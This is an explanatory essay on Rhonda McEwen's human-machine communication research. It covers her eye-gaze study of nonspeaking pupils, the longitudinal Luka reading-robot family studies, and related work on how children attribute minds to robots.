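# Rhonda McEwen on social robots, machine agency and human-machine communication

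## Human-machine communication and McEwen's part in it

Human-machine communication (HMC) is the study of communication in which a machine is one of the parties and not only the channel between people. Researchers study how people interpret their exchanges with voice assistants, chatbots, robots and other devices that take in messages and respond. Rhonda McEwen, a Canadian scholar of communication and information, came to the field from research on mobile phones and touchscreens. In HMC, she has studied eye-gaze devices in a special-needs classroom, a reading robot in family homes and, more recently, generative AI.

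McEwen took a first degree in sociology and management at the University of the West Indies in Trinidad, then an MBA in London and a master's degree in telecommunications in Colorado. She worked for Cable & Wireless, Deloitte and IBM before finishing a doctorate in information at the University of Toronto in 2009. In a curriculum vitae McEwen also lists a Canada Research Chair in "Tactile Interfaces, Communication and Cognition", running from 2016 to 2026, and the presidency of Victoria University, a college-sized institution within the University of Toronto, from 2022. Her next post has a confusingly similar name. The University of Victoria's *UVic appoints Dr. Rhonda McEwen as next president and vice-chancellor* gave 14 October 2026 as the start of a five-year term at that university, which is in British Columbia. She did take office: the minutes of 6 November in the University of Victoria's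 *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2026) record her first address to its Senate as president. (Bree McEwan, another communication researcher, with whom she shares a grant on virtual reality, is a different person.)

### What the field studies

Suppose someone texts a friend to ask whether it will rain, then asks a voice assistant the same question. The friend reads the text and answers. The assistant turns the speech into words, generates a reply and speaks it, without any person reading the question. The person who asked may thank the assistant, rephrase the question or swear at it. Both exchanges can take place on the same phone, so the difference between them is the source of the answer, not the hardware.

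Scholars of computer-mediated communication study the first case, asking how talk between people changes when it passes through a device and loses cues such as tone of voice. Researchers in human-computer interaction would study the second case and ask mostly about use, such as whether the assistant recognises the words and how many attempts a user needs. If the assistant has a body with a face that turns towards the speaker, it becomes a subject for human-robot interaction (HRI), the field that designs robots for contact with people and tests how people respond to them. Scholars of human-machine communication (HMC) study both the assistant and the robot, asking what kind of communicator people take the machine to be and what passes between person and machine.

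Human-machine communication (HMC) overlaps with human-robot interaction (HRI). In *Framing the Psycho-Social and Cultural Aspects of Human-Machine Communication*, Fortunati and Edwards (2022) describe a content analysis by Riley Richards, Patric Spence and Chad Edwards of more than 9,000 articles in 28 communication journals from 2011 to 2021. HRI was one of the most common settings in the articles on HMC, along with virtual and augmented reality. McEwen's work also spans both fields. In *Research*, a page of project summaries, McEwen asks whether people's interactions with robots "follow a similar trust pattern as human-human interactions". The question takes a topic from HRI and compares it with ordinary interaction between people, as a communication scholar would.

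The definition is harder to apply to machines that were not built to converse. Fortunati and Edwards cite as exemplary HMC research a study by Andrew Prahl, Rio Kin Ho Leung and Alicia Ning Shan Chua, who analysed what professional pilots wrote in an online forum after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Some pilots described a contest in which every gain for automation is a loss for human workers. Others wrote as if the machines' triumph were inevitable, and distrust had spread to the whole industry. If this study belongs to HMC, the field includes a good deal of industrial equipment. Otherwise, HMC scholars need to explain why a voice assistant is a party to communication and a flight computer is only an instrument. The definition's scope depends largely on the words "one of the parties", which people in the field interpret differently.

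The criticism of older communication models begins with their idea of a "channel". In the transmission model, which communication scholars inherited from the engineer Claude Shannon in the late 1940s, a source selects a message, a transmitter encodes it, a channel carries it, and a receiver decodes it for its destination. In a telephone call, the source and destination are people, and the equipment lies between them. A voice assistant doesn't fit this model well because it takes the place of the equipment but is also the destination of the question and the source of the answer.

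Andrea Guzman and Seth Lewis built a research agenda on this gap in 2020. They argued that AI systems designed to act as communicators do not fit theories that reserve that role for humans. The functional part of their agenda covers how people make sense of a machine as a communicator. The relational part covers how people relate to the machine and, through it, to themselves and others, and the metaphysical part covers where the lines between human, machine and communication fall. By 2022 there was some qualitative evidence on the boundaries people draw between humans, animals and machines, according to Fortunati and Edwards, who call for representative surveys that could show whether those boundaries are moving.

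One could reply to Guzman and Lewis that the sender is still human, because the assistant relays the decisions of the engineers and writers who made it. The assistant would then still be part of a channel between people. That seems right for a recorded announcement. It is less convincing for a reply that no employee wrote or foresaw, and even less so from the perspective of the person in the kitchen, who addresses the device and adjusts to what it does. Still, the argument establishes only that the channel model is incomplete. It does not settle whether a machine has to mean something by its words to count as a party to communication, a question that recurs throughout the debate about machine agency.

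Richards, Spence and Edwards found that only a small fraction of communication research dealt with HMC, though the number of articles had risen quickly since 2018. Their count probably understates the activity because it covers only communication journals. McEwen and Zhao Zhao, for example, published their robot studies in the proceedings of an engineering conference on HRI and in a robotics journal. The same analysis found that HMC researchers most often study interpersonal communication and relationships, which Fortunati and Edwards connect with a habit of approaching machines as interpersonal or "quasi-interpersonal" others. That habit deserves some suspicion, because a researcher who starts by treating the machine as a conversation partner, and asks people about it in those terms, has partly built in the finding that they treat it as one.

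Fortunati and Edwards defend experiments, which they admit are simplified and unrealistic, because they let researchers examine situations that do not yet exist outside the laboratory. Richards and colleagues wanted more qualitative and observational work. McEwen's best evidence on machines as partners is mostly qualitative and observational. It comes from a classroom and from family homes, where people had their own reasons to use the device.

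### From phones and tablets to machine partners

McEwen's early academic work belongs to the older tradition. The dissertation, *A World More Intimate*, was about the role of mobile phones in maintaining and extending social networks, with the phone as a link between people. McEwen's interest in machines that take part in conversation goes back further, at least as a consultant. In 2001, while at Deloitte, McEwen published a piece on voice-enabled services in the *Financial Times*, titled "Computers Have a Hard Time Speaking Our Language".

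McEwen's work on touch devices began in special education. In 2011 and 2012 McEwen led a project, with a federal grant of $57,000, on mobile technology as social and communication support for students on the autism spectrum. A 2012 paper with Campigotto and Demmans Epp covered an iOS application in special-needs classrooms, and McEwen's *Mediating Sociality* (2014) covered the use of iPod Touch devices in the classrooms of Canadian students with autism. A touchscreen in such a classroom can serve as augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which means methods and devices that supplement or replace speech or writing for people who have difficulty with them. For instance, a pupil touches a picture and the device speaks a word. The device is still mediating, as in the 2014 title, since the pupil is addressing a teacher or a classmate. But this mediation is odd because the device provides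 the voice and the pupil can only choose among words that somebody has already put there.

In her work with Adam Dubé, who held a postdoctoral fellowship under her from 2012 to 2015, McEwen turned from how devices mediate between people to how children interact with the devices themselves. In a study presented in 2014, they tracked the eye movements of Grade 2 children, who are about seven years old, to learn whether mathematics applications engaged or distracted them. The children used the applications on an iPad and on a LeapPad, a tablet made for children. *Do Gestures Matter?*, a 2015 paper on mathematics instruction, examined hand movements on the screen. In 2016 they combined information studies with cognitive psychology in *Intuitive or Idiomatic?*, on children's interaction with tablets. The title contrasts gestures that are obvious from the start with gestures that, like idioms in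 a foreign language, make sense only once learned.

Another of their 2016 papers concerns the factors behind "successful child-tablet communication", a phrase that implies the tablet is a party to the communication. If a child swipes where a tap was needed and nothing happens, most people would call that a failed command rather than failed communication. Two years earlier McEwen had used the word "mediating". Titles are weak evidence for a change of mind, and McEwen and Dubé also wrote of "child-tablet computer interaction" in 2016, but the wording shifts towards the position that HMC scholars were then working out. They followed the papers with a book, *Understanding Tablets from Early Childhood to Adulthood*, in 2017.

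McEwen brought an interest in the senses from her work on touchscreens into HMC. Her keynote to the HMC meeting at the International Communication Association's 2018 conference in Prague was titled "Sensory Communication", and in a talk in Boston the next year she asked whether friends who touch really understand each other. The transmission model largely leaves out the senses. It traces a message from sender to receiver, regardless of whether the receiver is touching, looking, sitting or standing.

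A virtual reality study suggests that whether students sit or stand can affect how much they learn from a simulation. McEwen, Michelle Lui, then a postdoctoral fellow, and the biologist Martha Mullally studied an undergraduate microbiology course with 234 students. The course already used peer instruction and a two-dimensional computer simulation. For 34 of the students, the team added an immersive simulation, viewed in a headset, of gene regulation, the process by which a cell turns genes on and off. The researchers tested the students' understanding, interviewed them, and recorded video, eye movements and physiological signals during the sessions. According to McEwen, students who sat during the simulation understood gene regulation significantly better at the end of the course than students who took the course as originally designed, and did better in the course overall. Students who stood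 did about as well as that comparison group.

The students' prior knowledge also seemed to play a part, and the groups were small, with 34 people divided between two postures. The advantage of sitting therefore needs to be replicated before it is used to design classrooms. The study was also about learning, and the headset gave students surroundings to move about in without requiring them to treat it as a partner. Its narrower relevance to HMC is that a person's posture may change what they get out of a machine, even when the content stays the same.

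In autumn 2019 McEwen taught a course at the University of Toronto Mississauga called "Human Perception and Communication". In autumn 2020 the same course number had the new name, "Human-Machine Communication", as its title. Her eye-gaze study, which treats the machine as a "communicative partner" for children who cannot readily speak, was also published in 2020.

### Building the field

That study came out in the first volume of *Human-Machine Communication*, an annual open-access journal published by the Communication and Social Robotics Labs, a research group in the United States. By the fourth volume (2022), McEwen was on the editorial board, as were Guzman, Lewis and Steve Jones, a communication scholar at the University of Illinois Chicago. In a field this young, the same few people set the research agenda, judge the papers and edit the reference works. That probably helped HMC settle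 on a vocabulary quickly. It also makes agreement within the journal about machines as communicators weaker evidence than the same agreement among researchers who had reached it separately.

In 2021 McEwen and Lui edited a special issue of *Communication Studies* with ten articles and wrote its introduction. They called it "Understanding each other when communicating in emerging technology mediated environments". The word "mediated" reappears here, a year after the eye-gaze paper. This is consistent with the earlier work, because people in a classroom or a virtual world can communicate both through machines and with them in the same hour. A researcher who dropped the older vocabulary would miss the communication that happens through machines.

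The largest of these projects is the *Handbook of Human-Machine Communication*, a 640-page collection that Guzman, McEwen and Jones edited for Sage in 2023. Jones and McEwen also wrote a chapter for it on HMC and computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the field that studies how groups use computers to work together. CSCW researchers have long studied how people coordinate through software, as when two colleagues edit a shared document and the software carries each one's changes to the other. The two fields overlap awkwardly when an AI assistant drafts a paragraph and one of the colleagues rewrites it, because someone then has to decide whether to count the assistant as part of the software or as a member of the group.

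## Whether a device can be a communicative partner: the eye-gaze study

Whether a machine is software or a member of the group is also a question in classrooms where a computer speaks for a child. In *Interlocutors and Interactions*, McEwen, Atcha and colleagues (2020) followed 12 pupils who could not speak or easily use their hands, and who communicated by looking at pictures on a screen. The researchers conclude that the device was both a tool and a communicative partner for the pupils. They have some evidence that it helped, but less that it was a partner, partly because they start from a theory in which the device is already a participant.

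### The argument for a third participant

McEwen and colleagues begin their argument by citing the sociologist Niklas Luhmann for the idea that communication succeeds only when understanding is mutual. They add that anyone who uses a digital device to communicate is also communicating with the device. A pupil who wants to tell her teacher something must first get the machine to register her choice, and she learns from its response whether it has.

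The remaining premise comes from Wanda Orlikowski and Lucy Suchman, who study how people work with technology. They hold that people and technologies shape each other in use, so a researcher should not put either at the centre. Orlikowski goes further, holding that neither the social nor the material exists without the other. McEwen and colleagues conclude that the technology is "an active participant in the communication taking place".

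But a light switch also affects what people do. It responds the same way to every press, a child can learn how it works, and its height on the wall determines who can use it. If mutual shaping were enough to make a device a participant, light switches and chairs would be participants too. Unlike the switch, an eye tracker produces words, but so does a push-button with a recorded phrase. The eye tracker differs from that button mainly in offering more phrases and needing only a look.

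Luhmann's condition would exclude the switch, which understands nothing, and arguably the eye tracker too. McEwen and colleagues write that the exchange required both sides "to have an accurate understanding of what was necessary for success". This is true of a pupil who has learned that holding her gaze on a picture produces a voice. For the device, it can only mean that the camera estimated her gaze correctly and the software matched that position to a recording, which is understanding only in the weak sense that a lift understands which floor its passengers want.

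A more modest version of the argument seems right. Researchers should study the device as well as the pupil and the teacher, because otherwise they will miss whatever it contributes. This advice about method holds whether or not the device is a partner.

### Twelve pupils and a request for water

McEwen and colleagues collected their data in 2016 and 2017 at a special-needs school in downtown Toronto. The pupils were aged 4 to 12. Four had Rett syndrome, a genetic condition that mostly affects girls and typically takes away speech and the use of the hands. The others had cerebral palsy, brain injuries, a seizure disorder or other conditions.

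A camera tracked each pupil's gaze across scenes such as a farm or a birthday party. When a pupil's gaze selected a picture, the software played a recorded word or phrase. Eleven of the 12 pupils already had some experience of eye-gaze communication. Without electronics, an adult holds up two objects and watches which one the child looks at. With the computer tracking the child's gaze, the adult can respond to the message instead.

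The researchers drew a triangle of pupil, teacher and technology, and labelled the technology "tool or partner". Three classroom teachers filmed sessions twice a week for three months. The pupils worked either with their regular teachers or with other school staff who did not know them personally. After training with voice samples, both groups of adults used an inflected tone in some sessions and a neutral one in others. The researchers varied the tone because earlier researchers disagreed about voice affect, the amount of emotion in a speaker's tone. Girls with Rett syndrome had communicated more when their mothers read to them animatedly, but other researchers recommended a neutral tone for children who find emotional speech hard to process.

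One transcript shows how the triangle worked. A four-year-old girl with Rett syndrome asked for water through the device, and her regular teacher pretended to pour some. The device then played "Can you help me?" from a picture of a figure with a toothbrush. The teacher mimed brushing the girl's teeth, and she smiled. About seven minutes into the session, the teacher asked what else was on the screen, and the device played the same request for help. The teacher asked what kind of help she wanted, since they had just done her teeth. The girl, who had been looking at the teacher, turned her head slightly back towards the screen. The cursor lit up around a tap, and the device played "I need water." The teacher pretended to gasp and offered to get her an actual drink.

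The girl may have been thirsty, she may have wanted the pouring game again, or her eyes may have landed on the tap as her head turned. She only looked at a picture, and the device turned the look into a first-person sentence containing the word "need". The transcript ends with the teacher's offer, so it does not show whether she wanted the drink.

When the request for help made no sense, the teacher asked about it and the girl's next selection served as an answer. The device could not ask what she meant or notice that the same phrase had come up twice. Repairing a misunderstanding seems a better test of partnership than affecting the exchange, and the device took no part in the repair here. It did let the girl choose the next topic without her teacher having to guess from her eyes, which matters a great deal to a child with so few other ways to choose.

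### What the results support

The main measure of progress was the Communication Matrix, an assessment for people at the earliest stages of communication, scored out of 160. Eleven pupils completed it before and after the three months. Their average rose from 41.00 to 52.91, and the rise was statistically significant on a paired t-test, which compares each pupil's scores before and after (t(10) = 3.01, p < .05). Eight pupils improved, one stayed the same and two scored lower. McEwen and colleagues suggest that the two small declines may be measurement error. If so, some of the smaller gains may be error too.

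The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 21 points for the average gain, and a correlation of about 0.75 between a pupil's starting score and their gain. The pupils who could already communicate most therefore seem to have benefited most, and the average gain of 12 points is a poor guide to what a teacher should expect for a pupil who starts near the bottom.

The scores also cannot show that the device caused the gain, because there was no control group. The pupils also had three months of ordinary teaching, extra attention from adults and, in some cases, time to mature a little. Teachers noticed improvements six months after the testing ended, but the researchers did not repeat the assessment then. Measurement is a further problem for the four pupils with Rett syndrome. A 2025 review of 57 studies, *Communication Abilities, Assessment Procedures, and Intervention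 Approaches in Rett Syndrome*, found no standardised communication assessment made specifically for people with the condition.

A control group is possible in a small school, though hard to arrange. The 2025 trial *At-School Telerehabilitation for Rett Syndrome* randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a six-month programme of cognitive and communication training. Special education teachers ran the programme at school with a remote therapist.

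The teacher's tone of voice had the clearest effect in the Toronto study. Sessions averaged 148.61 seconds when the adult used an inflected tone and 92.96 seconds when the tone was neutral (p < .001). Familiarity mattered less. Sessions with an unfamiliar adult who spoke expressively averaged 144 seconds, compared with 96 seconds for a familiar adult who spoke neutrally. Overall, sessions with familiar adults were about 23 seconds longer, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .307). But session lengths varied so much that the study could easily have missed a one-minute advantage for familiar adults.

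McEwen and colleagues treat a long session as a successful one, citing earlier research that links prolonged communication with successful interaction. This is reasonable for play but less so for requests, since a child who asks for water presumably wants it quickly. An expressive teacher may also prolong a session because the teacher is enjoying it. The researchers do not say that they assigned the tones at random, so a teacher might have spoken more flatly on days when the child was tired.

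In the abstract, McEwen and colleagues call voice affect a strong determinant of success between the pupils and both their partners, human and machine. But they varied only the teacher's voice, while the device played its recordings as usual. On a charitable reading, the claim still covers the machine, because they defined session time as the time that pupil and device spent interacting, and the teacher's tone predicted how long that lasted. Since this finding is about the teacher's influence, testing whether the machine's own voice matters would require recording its phrases in both tones while the teacher's tone stayed the same.

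The session counts are also hard to reconcile. McEwen and colleagues report 164 sessions and an average of 9.25 per pupil, but 12 pupils at that average would make only 111 sessions. They give a tone of voice for 84 sessions, about half of the total, and their two tables give different numbers of sessions with familiar and unfamiliar adults. The average for all 164 sessions, 154.54 seconds, is higher than the average for either tone. Its standard deviation of 32.20 is too small to describe individual sessions, given how widely the inflected ones alone varied, though it may describe the pupils' averages. These problems don't overturn the large difference between the tones, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

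McEwen and colleagues suggest that the device, as a consistent presence, made up for some of the unfamiliarity between pupil and teacher. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the unfamiliar staff knew the school and were well trained. The study had no sessions without the device, which would be needed to choose between the two explanations.

### Whose message it is

An adult who helps a child communicate may end up supplying the message. McEwen and colleagues raise this worry themselves, using the example of facilitated communication, in which a facilitator supports a person's hand, wrist or arm while the person points at pictures or types. Researchers can test who is producing the words by showing the facilitator and the person different pictures and checking which one the person's answer names. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021) report in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated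 Communication* that most controlled studies with autistic participants failed to confirm that the participants were the authors.

Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022), in *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, argue for restoring the standing of facilitated communication, drawing on existing studies and the experience of autistic adults who use it. Personal accounts deserve a hearing, but they cannot settle who wrote the messages if the accounts were themselves given through facilitated communication.

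An eye tracker removes the most obvious route for this influence, since a camera reads the child's gaze and nobody holds the child's arm. That is an advantage over facilitated communication, and over the method with two objects, where the adult decides what the child looked at. But adults still choose the pictures, record the phrases, prompt the child and interpret the result. The girl in the transcript could ask for water because somebody had put a picture of a tap on the screen, but she may have had no picture for asking someone to open the window.

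The device also has to distinguish looking from choosing. *Assessment of Gaze Fixations and Shifts in Children with Cerebral Palsy* (2025) explains that children with severe motor impairments may use controlled eye movements to signal a message, which specialists call eye pointing. But people also look at things without meaning to communicate, and an eye tracker can turn an idle look into a spoken request. To check whether a choice was intended, a teacher could move the pictures around and see if the child still chooses the picture of the tap, or ask about something only the child has seen. McEwen and colleagues did not report such a check.

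Authorship is clearer when the user can spell. *Multidisciplinary rehabilitation and eye tracker-assisted communication in locked-in syndrome*, a 2026 case report, describes a patient who could at first answer only yes or no by blinking, then learned to select ready-made words with an eye tracker. From the third month, with more than five sessions a day, the patient began to write short text messages. Few of the Toronto pupils were close to this stage. For them, a device that used a language model to turn a glance into a fluent sentence would make authorship harder to judge, because more of the wording would come from the machine.

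### Other research on eye-gaze devices

Lui and several of the same co-authors published a follow-up in 2021 on user experiences of eye-gaze technology in classrooms. It moved from the theory of partnership to how well the devices work in ordinary settings, which is more useful for a school to know. Because much of the team was the same, it is not an independent check on the 2020 results.

Independent evidence was scarce when the Toronto study began. Karlsson and Allsop (2018), in *Eye-Gaze Control Technology for Children, Adolescents and Adults With Cerebral Palsy*, searched for studies with objective data up to June 2016 and found two. More evidence exists now, but little of it concerns children like these. Catalano, Abbondio and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking for Rehabilitation and Training in Paediatric Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, reviewed 33 studies of gaze-controlled training.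 Most dealt with autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Three covered dyskinetic cerebral palsy, which causes involuntary movements, and one covered Rett syndrome.

Research on mainstream classrooms has similar limits. In *From Research to Classroom*, Salleh and Rajaratnam (2025) reviewed 33 studies of assistive technology, five of which involved eye-gaze systems. The median study had 10 participants, and most lasted 12 weeks or less. Salleh and Rajaratnam found that even advanced devices did little without explicit teaching and continued coaching for teachers. This fits the Toronto finding that the adult's manner mattered, although the review left out studies confined to special schools.

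Hsieh, Borgestig and colleagues (2021) provide the most useful comparison in *Communicative Interaction with and without Eye-Gaze Technology between Children and Youths*, because they filmed the same people with and without the eye-gaze device. They studied six pairs in Sweden, Dubai and the United States, each with a young person aged 4 to 19 and a parent, teacher or therapist. They counted what each person did rather than timing sessions. The young people started or redirected the conversation 1.30 times a minute with the device and 0.43 times without it. Their partners made 3.51 requests a minute with the device and 5.16 without it.

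These counts are better evidence than session length that a child has gained some control of a conversation, but they are still tentative. The result for initiations only just reached significance (p = .0485), and the researchers chose videos that showed each young person at their best. They also note that the adults may have waited longer because they knew the children were learning to use the device. One pupil, Laura, hardly benefited. She had trouble controlling the screen with her eyes, and during a structured school task her teacher took more than seven turns a minute with or without the device.

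Hsieh and colleagues treat the eye tracker as a mode of communication, alongside speech and gesture, and report its effects without calling it a partner. They excluded four child-adult pairs because the videos showed only the children playing cause-and-effect games on the screen, with no communication between child and adult. On McEwen's account, those children were communicating with the machine.

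## How children and families treat a robot

A child alone with a reading robot is in much the same position as those children. No adult has to be involved, so any communication is with the machine. Zhao Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Guelph in Ontario, and McEwen first studied one such robot in family homes in 2021. When they went back four years later, nearly all the families still had it, although the children had outgrown it. This is good evidence that a household can grow fond of a robot, but much weaker evidence that children think it has a mind.

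### Six months with Luka

Luka is an owl-shaped social robot, about 24 cm tall, that sits on a table. Social robots are built to interact with people through social signals such as speech, gaze or expression. When a child opens a picture book in front of Luka, its camera recognises the book. Luka then reads aloud from its library of stored titles, following along as the child turns the pages, while a screen shows its eyes. It can't walk about or hold a free conversation, so its interaction with the child is narrow.

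In 2021 Zhao and McEwen followed 20 families with children aged 3 to 6 for 180 days. They explained the features of the robot, a talking owl, and let the families use it as they liked, then collected usage logs, questionnaires and interviews. They published results in *'Let's read a book together'* (2022), which focuses on the parents' perspectives. They conclude in the abstract that a robot with reading as its main function can attract parents as buyers and keep children using its various features for a long time. The study took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the children presumably had fewer other things to do than usual.

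*The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) also reports that the first study found learning gains. The 2022 abstract mentions none. Children of this age learn a good deal about reading in six months anyway, so without a comparison group it would be hard to attribute any gains to the robot.

Accounts of the families also differ. According to the 2025 paper, each family lived in the Greater Toronto Area and had recently bought its Luka. But Zhao writes in *'One child called the robot "my little brother"'* that the researchers "placed" the robot in the 20 homes. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, Zhao puts the families in Canada and the United States. The journal paper is probably right on both points, since the 2022 abstract also refers to buyers and a methods section is usually written more carefully than a popular article. If the families bought the robot, they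 were keen on it from the start and had a reason to keep it.

### Four years later

Between March and May 2025, Zhao and McEwen interviewed 19 of the 20 families; the other had moved abroad. The children were now 7 to 10. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Fifteen took place in the families' homes, and all but one included the child from the original study. The researchers asked to see where the robot was and invited the children to draw how they had used it at five and how they used it now.

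Eighteen of the 19 families still had their Luka. They reported using it far less after the first year, with use steady but low by the third and fourth years. Most kept it somewhere visible. Ten families still brought it out occasionally to tell stories or entertain, and some had passed it on to a younger sibling. One family used it to remind the children of their chores, which sometimes worked better than a reminder from a parent.

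Twelve families described an emotional attachment to the Luka robot, and eight children said it was like a friend or part of the family. Lucas, aged 9, called it "kind of like my little brother". Eleven families stressed what it symbolised, usually the child's early years or the achievement of learning to read. Parents were attached too, and one father admitted that he was the one who had argued against giving it away.

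Some children's relationships with the robot changed as they grew. Emma, aged 8, said she was now the teacher and Luka was sometimes her student. Ella, also 8 and anxious about the dark, took Luka to her room for a story or soft music, and her mother said it made Ella feel as if someone was there. Another parent cheered up a child called Jia after a bad day by using what the family called parrot mode, in which an adult types words into an app and Luka speaks them. In that mode the robot is again a channel between two people, although it may not seem so to the child. Zhao and McEwen do not say whether Jia knows who is typing.

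Zhao and McEwen use the idea of domestication to explain why families kept a robot they hardly used. Domestication is the process by which a household gives a new technology a place, a routine and a meaning, and they take its stages from the media scholars Silverstone and Haddon. A family appropriates the robot by acquiring and accepting it. They objectify it by deciding where it goes, as when one family put a doily under theirs, and incorporate it by fitting it into a routine, such as reading at bedtime. In conversion, the family uses the robot to tell other people something about themselves, as when one parent showed visitors "the little guy that taught Ben to read".

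Of these, only incorporation requires the robot to do much. After the bedtime reading stopped, the family still had the robot in its place on the shelf and their story about Ben, neither of which required turning it on. Zhao and McEwen propose adding a stage of "post-functional retention" to the theory, for devices that people keep mainly for sentimental or symbolic reasons.

This describes what the families did better than it explains it, because the theory could have accommodated the opposite result just as easily. If most families had thrown Luka out, one would say that domestication had failed. It is also unclear how much of this is specific to robots. Several interviewees pointed out that parents keep baby books and favourite blankets too, and a 24 cm owl takes up little room. It would help to know how many of the same families still had the tablet or stuffed animal their child was using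 in 2021.

### How far to trust the follow-up

The finding that 18 families still had the robot is much better supported than the reasons they gave for keeping it. Zhao and McEwen suggest that attachment contributed, but their numbers can't show this. The mother in the one family that parted with its Luka said that her daughter had seen it more as a tool than a friend. If that family was not among the 12 attached ones, all 12 attached families kept the robot, and so did six of the other seven. But even if attachment had made no difference, there would have been a 7 in 19 chance that the one family to part with its robot came from those seven.

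The researchers had usage logs in 2021 but relied on families' memories in 2025, so they had only recollections of the decline in use and the children's changing feelings. Fifteen families described the robot as passing from novelty to routine to nostalgia. People could naturally describe any childhood possession this way, and Zhao and McEwen acknowledge that people may idealise the past and that families who had joined the first study were probably keener on technology than most. Their questions may also have encouraged warm answers, since they asked whether the family had a name for the robot and whether parents thought it had a personality.

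The paper is also inconsistent about Family 15. It identifies them as the household that gave its robot away, but quotes a mother from Family 15 on what the robot symbolises and lists the family among those displaying it. One of these labels may be wrong. The account of how that robot left also becomes more elaborate with each retelling. In the interview, the mother said that they had moved to a smaller home and that her daughter agreed to let a younger cousin have it. The paper's discussion mentions charging the robot one last time and calls this a ritual. In the later Conversation article, the family held a small "retirement ceremony".

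### Believing, pretending and caring

A child may believe that a robot has feelings, pretend that it does, or care about it without doing either. Some examples in the interviews are easy to misread without distinguishing between these responses.

Ethan, aged 9, cried when his family left Luka unplugged and its battery ran flat. "He's dead! We killed him!" he said, and he sighed with relief when it restarted. His mother concluded that he truly cared about the robot, which seems right, but it is much harder to say whether he believed it had died. People call a flat battery dead without meaning it literally, but they don't usually cry about it. Children do cry, though, over lost teddy bears that they know aren't alive. Ethan's relief would make equal sense if he thought the robot had come back to life or if he had feared that something he loved was broken.

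Ten children speculated that Luka had feelings or got lonely when left switched off for too long, usually with a sheepish laugh. Zhao and McEwen read the laugh as a sign that the children knew they were pretending. Most probably did, but a nine-year-old who half believed it might also laugh out of embarrassment at saying so to a researcher. Lucas more clearly cared about Luka without believing it had feelings. He said he knew it was a robot but would be sad if it was gone.

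When Zhao and McEwen showed five families a summary of their findings, one parent explained that discarding Luka felt wrong, "like throwing away a gift", and that this had nothing to do with thinking the robot was alive. Someone who keeps an ugly vase from an aunt does so out of consideration for the aunt. Similarly, this parent may have felt an obligation to the child's early years, or to the people who shared them, with the robot as a reminder. It would be a mistake to count this family's behaviour as anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that is not human.

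### What controlled studies add

An experiment with 144 children aged 8 and 9 tested whether changing what children believe about a robot changes how they feel about it. Some of them learned that Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, lacked human psychological capacities such as emotions and self-consciousness. These children saw the robot as less alive and less like a person than a control group did, and they trusted it less, but they felt no less close to it. This fits the examples of Lucas and the parent with the gift. It seems that people can stay fond of a robot after they stop believing it has feelings. But the children knew Nao only from an experiment, and their closeness to it may differ from the attachment that forms over years of bedtime stories.

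In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11, mostly at a science museum or in a laboratory in the northeastern United States. Each child watched videos of about 20 seconds showing Nao, an Amazon Alexa voice assistant and a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The researchers then asked whether each machine could feel pain, think or know good from bad, and whether it was okay to hit it or yell at it. They scored most answers from 0 (no, or okay) to 3 (a lot, or very much not okay).

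The children's answers fell into three clusters, which Flanagan and colleagues named experience, mind and moral treatment.

| Machine | Experience, such as pain or fear | Mind, such as thinking | Moral treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao | 0.83 | 1.19 | 1.92 |
| Roomba | 0.35 | 0.66 | 1.84 |

Children attributed almost no inner life to the Roomba vacuum cleaner, yet they objected to mistreating it about as strongly as they objected to mistreating the humanoid. Alexa scored 1.95 on moral treatment. The children may have objected to hitting because adults teach them not to hit things, especially expensive things that belong to someone else. That doesn't explain why they objected to yelling, which does a Roomba no harm. Perhaps they were applying a general rule about good manners. Asking the same questions about a toaster would have helped test this.

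The scores for all three clusters fell with age. Moral treatment scores fell by 0.14 points per year, or about one point between the ages of 4 and 11, so older children showed less concern for machines. Experience scores fell faster, by 0.18 to 0.25 points per year. These are comparisons between children of different ages, not measurements of the same children over time.

When the children were told that someone had programmed a machine to do something harmless, such as cleaning only the bedroom, 54% to 58% said that it could have done otherwise. Older children were less likely to say so. Some younger children may not have understood what "programmed" meant, though 13 of the 16 children who received a definition also said that the machine could choose. When a machine hurt someone's toe, hardly any children thought it had done so on purpose (7% for Nao and 3% for Roomba).

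The best evidence on how the same children change over time comes from a panel study by Kühne, Peter, de Jong and Barco, who questioned 8- and 9-year-olds about a social robot in six waves. According to Zhao and McEwen's summary, the children anthropomorphised the robot most at the first encounter and generally did so less over time, although some continued at a moderate or high level. If the Luka children followed the usual pattern, they came to see the robot as less human during the years in which their families decided to keep it. That would count against any explanation that families keep robots because they mistake them for people.

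Asking children what they think has limits, and Zhao and McEwen have since turned to physiological signals. Their 2025 conference paper, *The Heartbeat of Engagement*, uses these signals to explore young children's interactions with a reading pen, a robot and a human. The pen is a useful comparison because, if it also reads aloud, it does some of what the robot does but has no face. Physiological signals may show how aroused a child is, but a child's heart can beat faster from delight or from nerves, whether the child believes the robot has feelings or is playing along.

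A related study, *Robotic reading companions can mitigate oral reading anxiety in children*, used physiological measures to compare the same children's anxiety when they read aloud to a robot and to a human. As the title indicates, reading to the robot was less stressful, possibly because children do not expect a robot to judge them. If so, the robot is a good audience partly because children see it as less of a person, and making a robot more humanlike might not always make it a better partner.

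How much a family uses a robot depends on more than the child's relationship with it. Researchers put another reading robot in 14 homes for four weeks one summer and found that holidays, visiting relatives and the parents' involvement all affected how children aged 10 to 12 took to it.

### When the maker shuts the robot down

Luka's basic functions did not depend on outside servers, so each family could decide when to stop using it. Families who owned Moxie, a small blue robot with a large expressive face, did not have that choice. Its maker, Embodied, sold it for $799 and had designed it with autistic children in mind, according to Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust*. In 2024 Embodied lost its funding and announced that it would close. Moxie relied on servers that the company could no longer pay for, so all the robots were going to stop working.

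AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* reported that owners would also get no refunds, warranty cover or repairs, and that those buying in instalments still had to pay. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them break the news in terms suited to their child's age. According to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*, some parents offered to pay much higher subscription fees, and some allegedly suggested buying the company.

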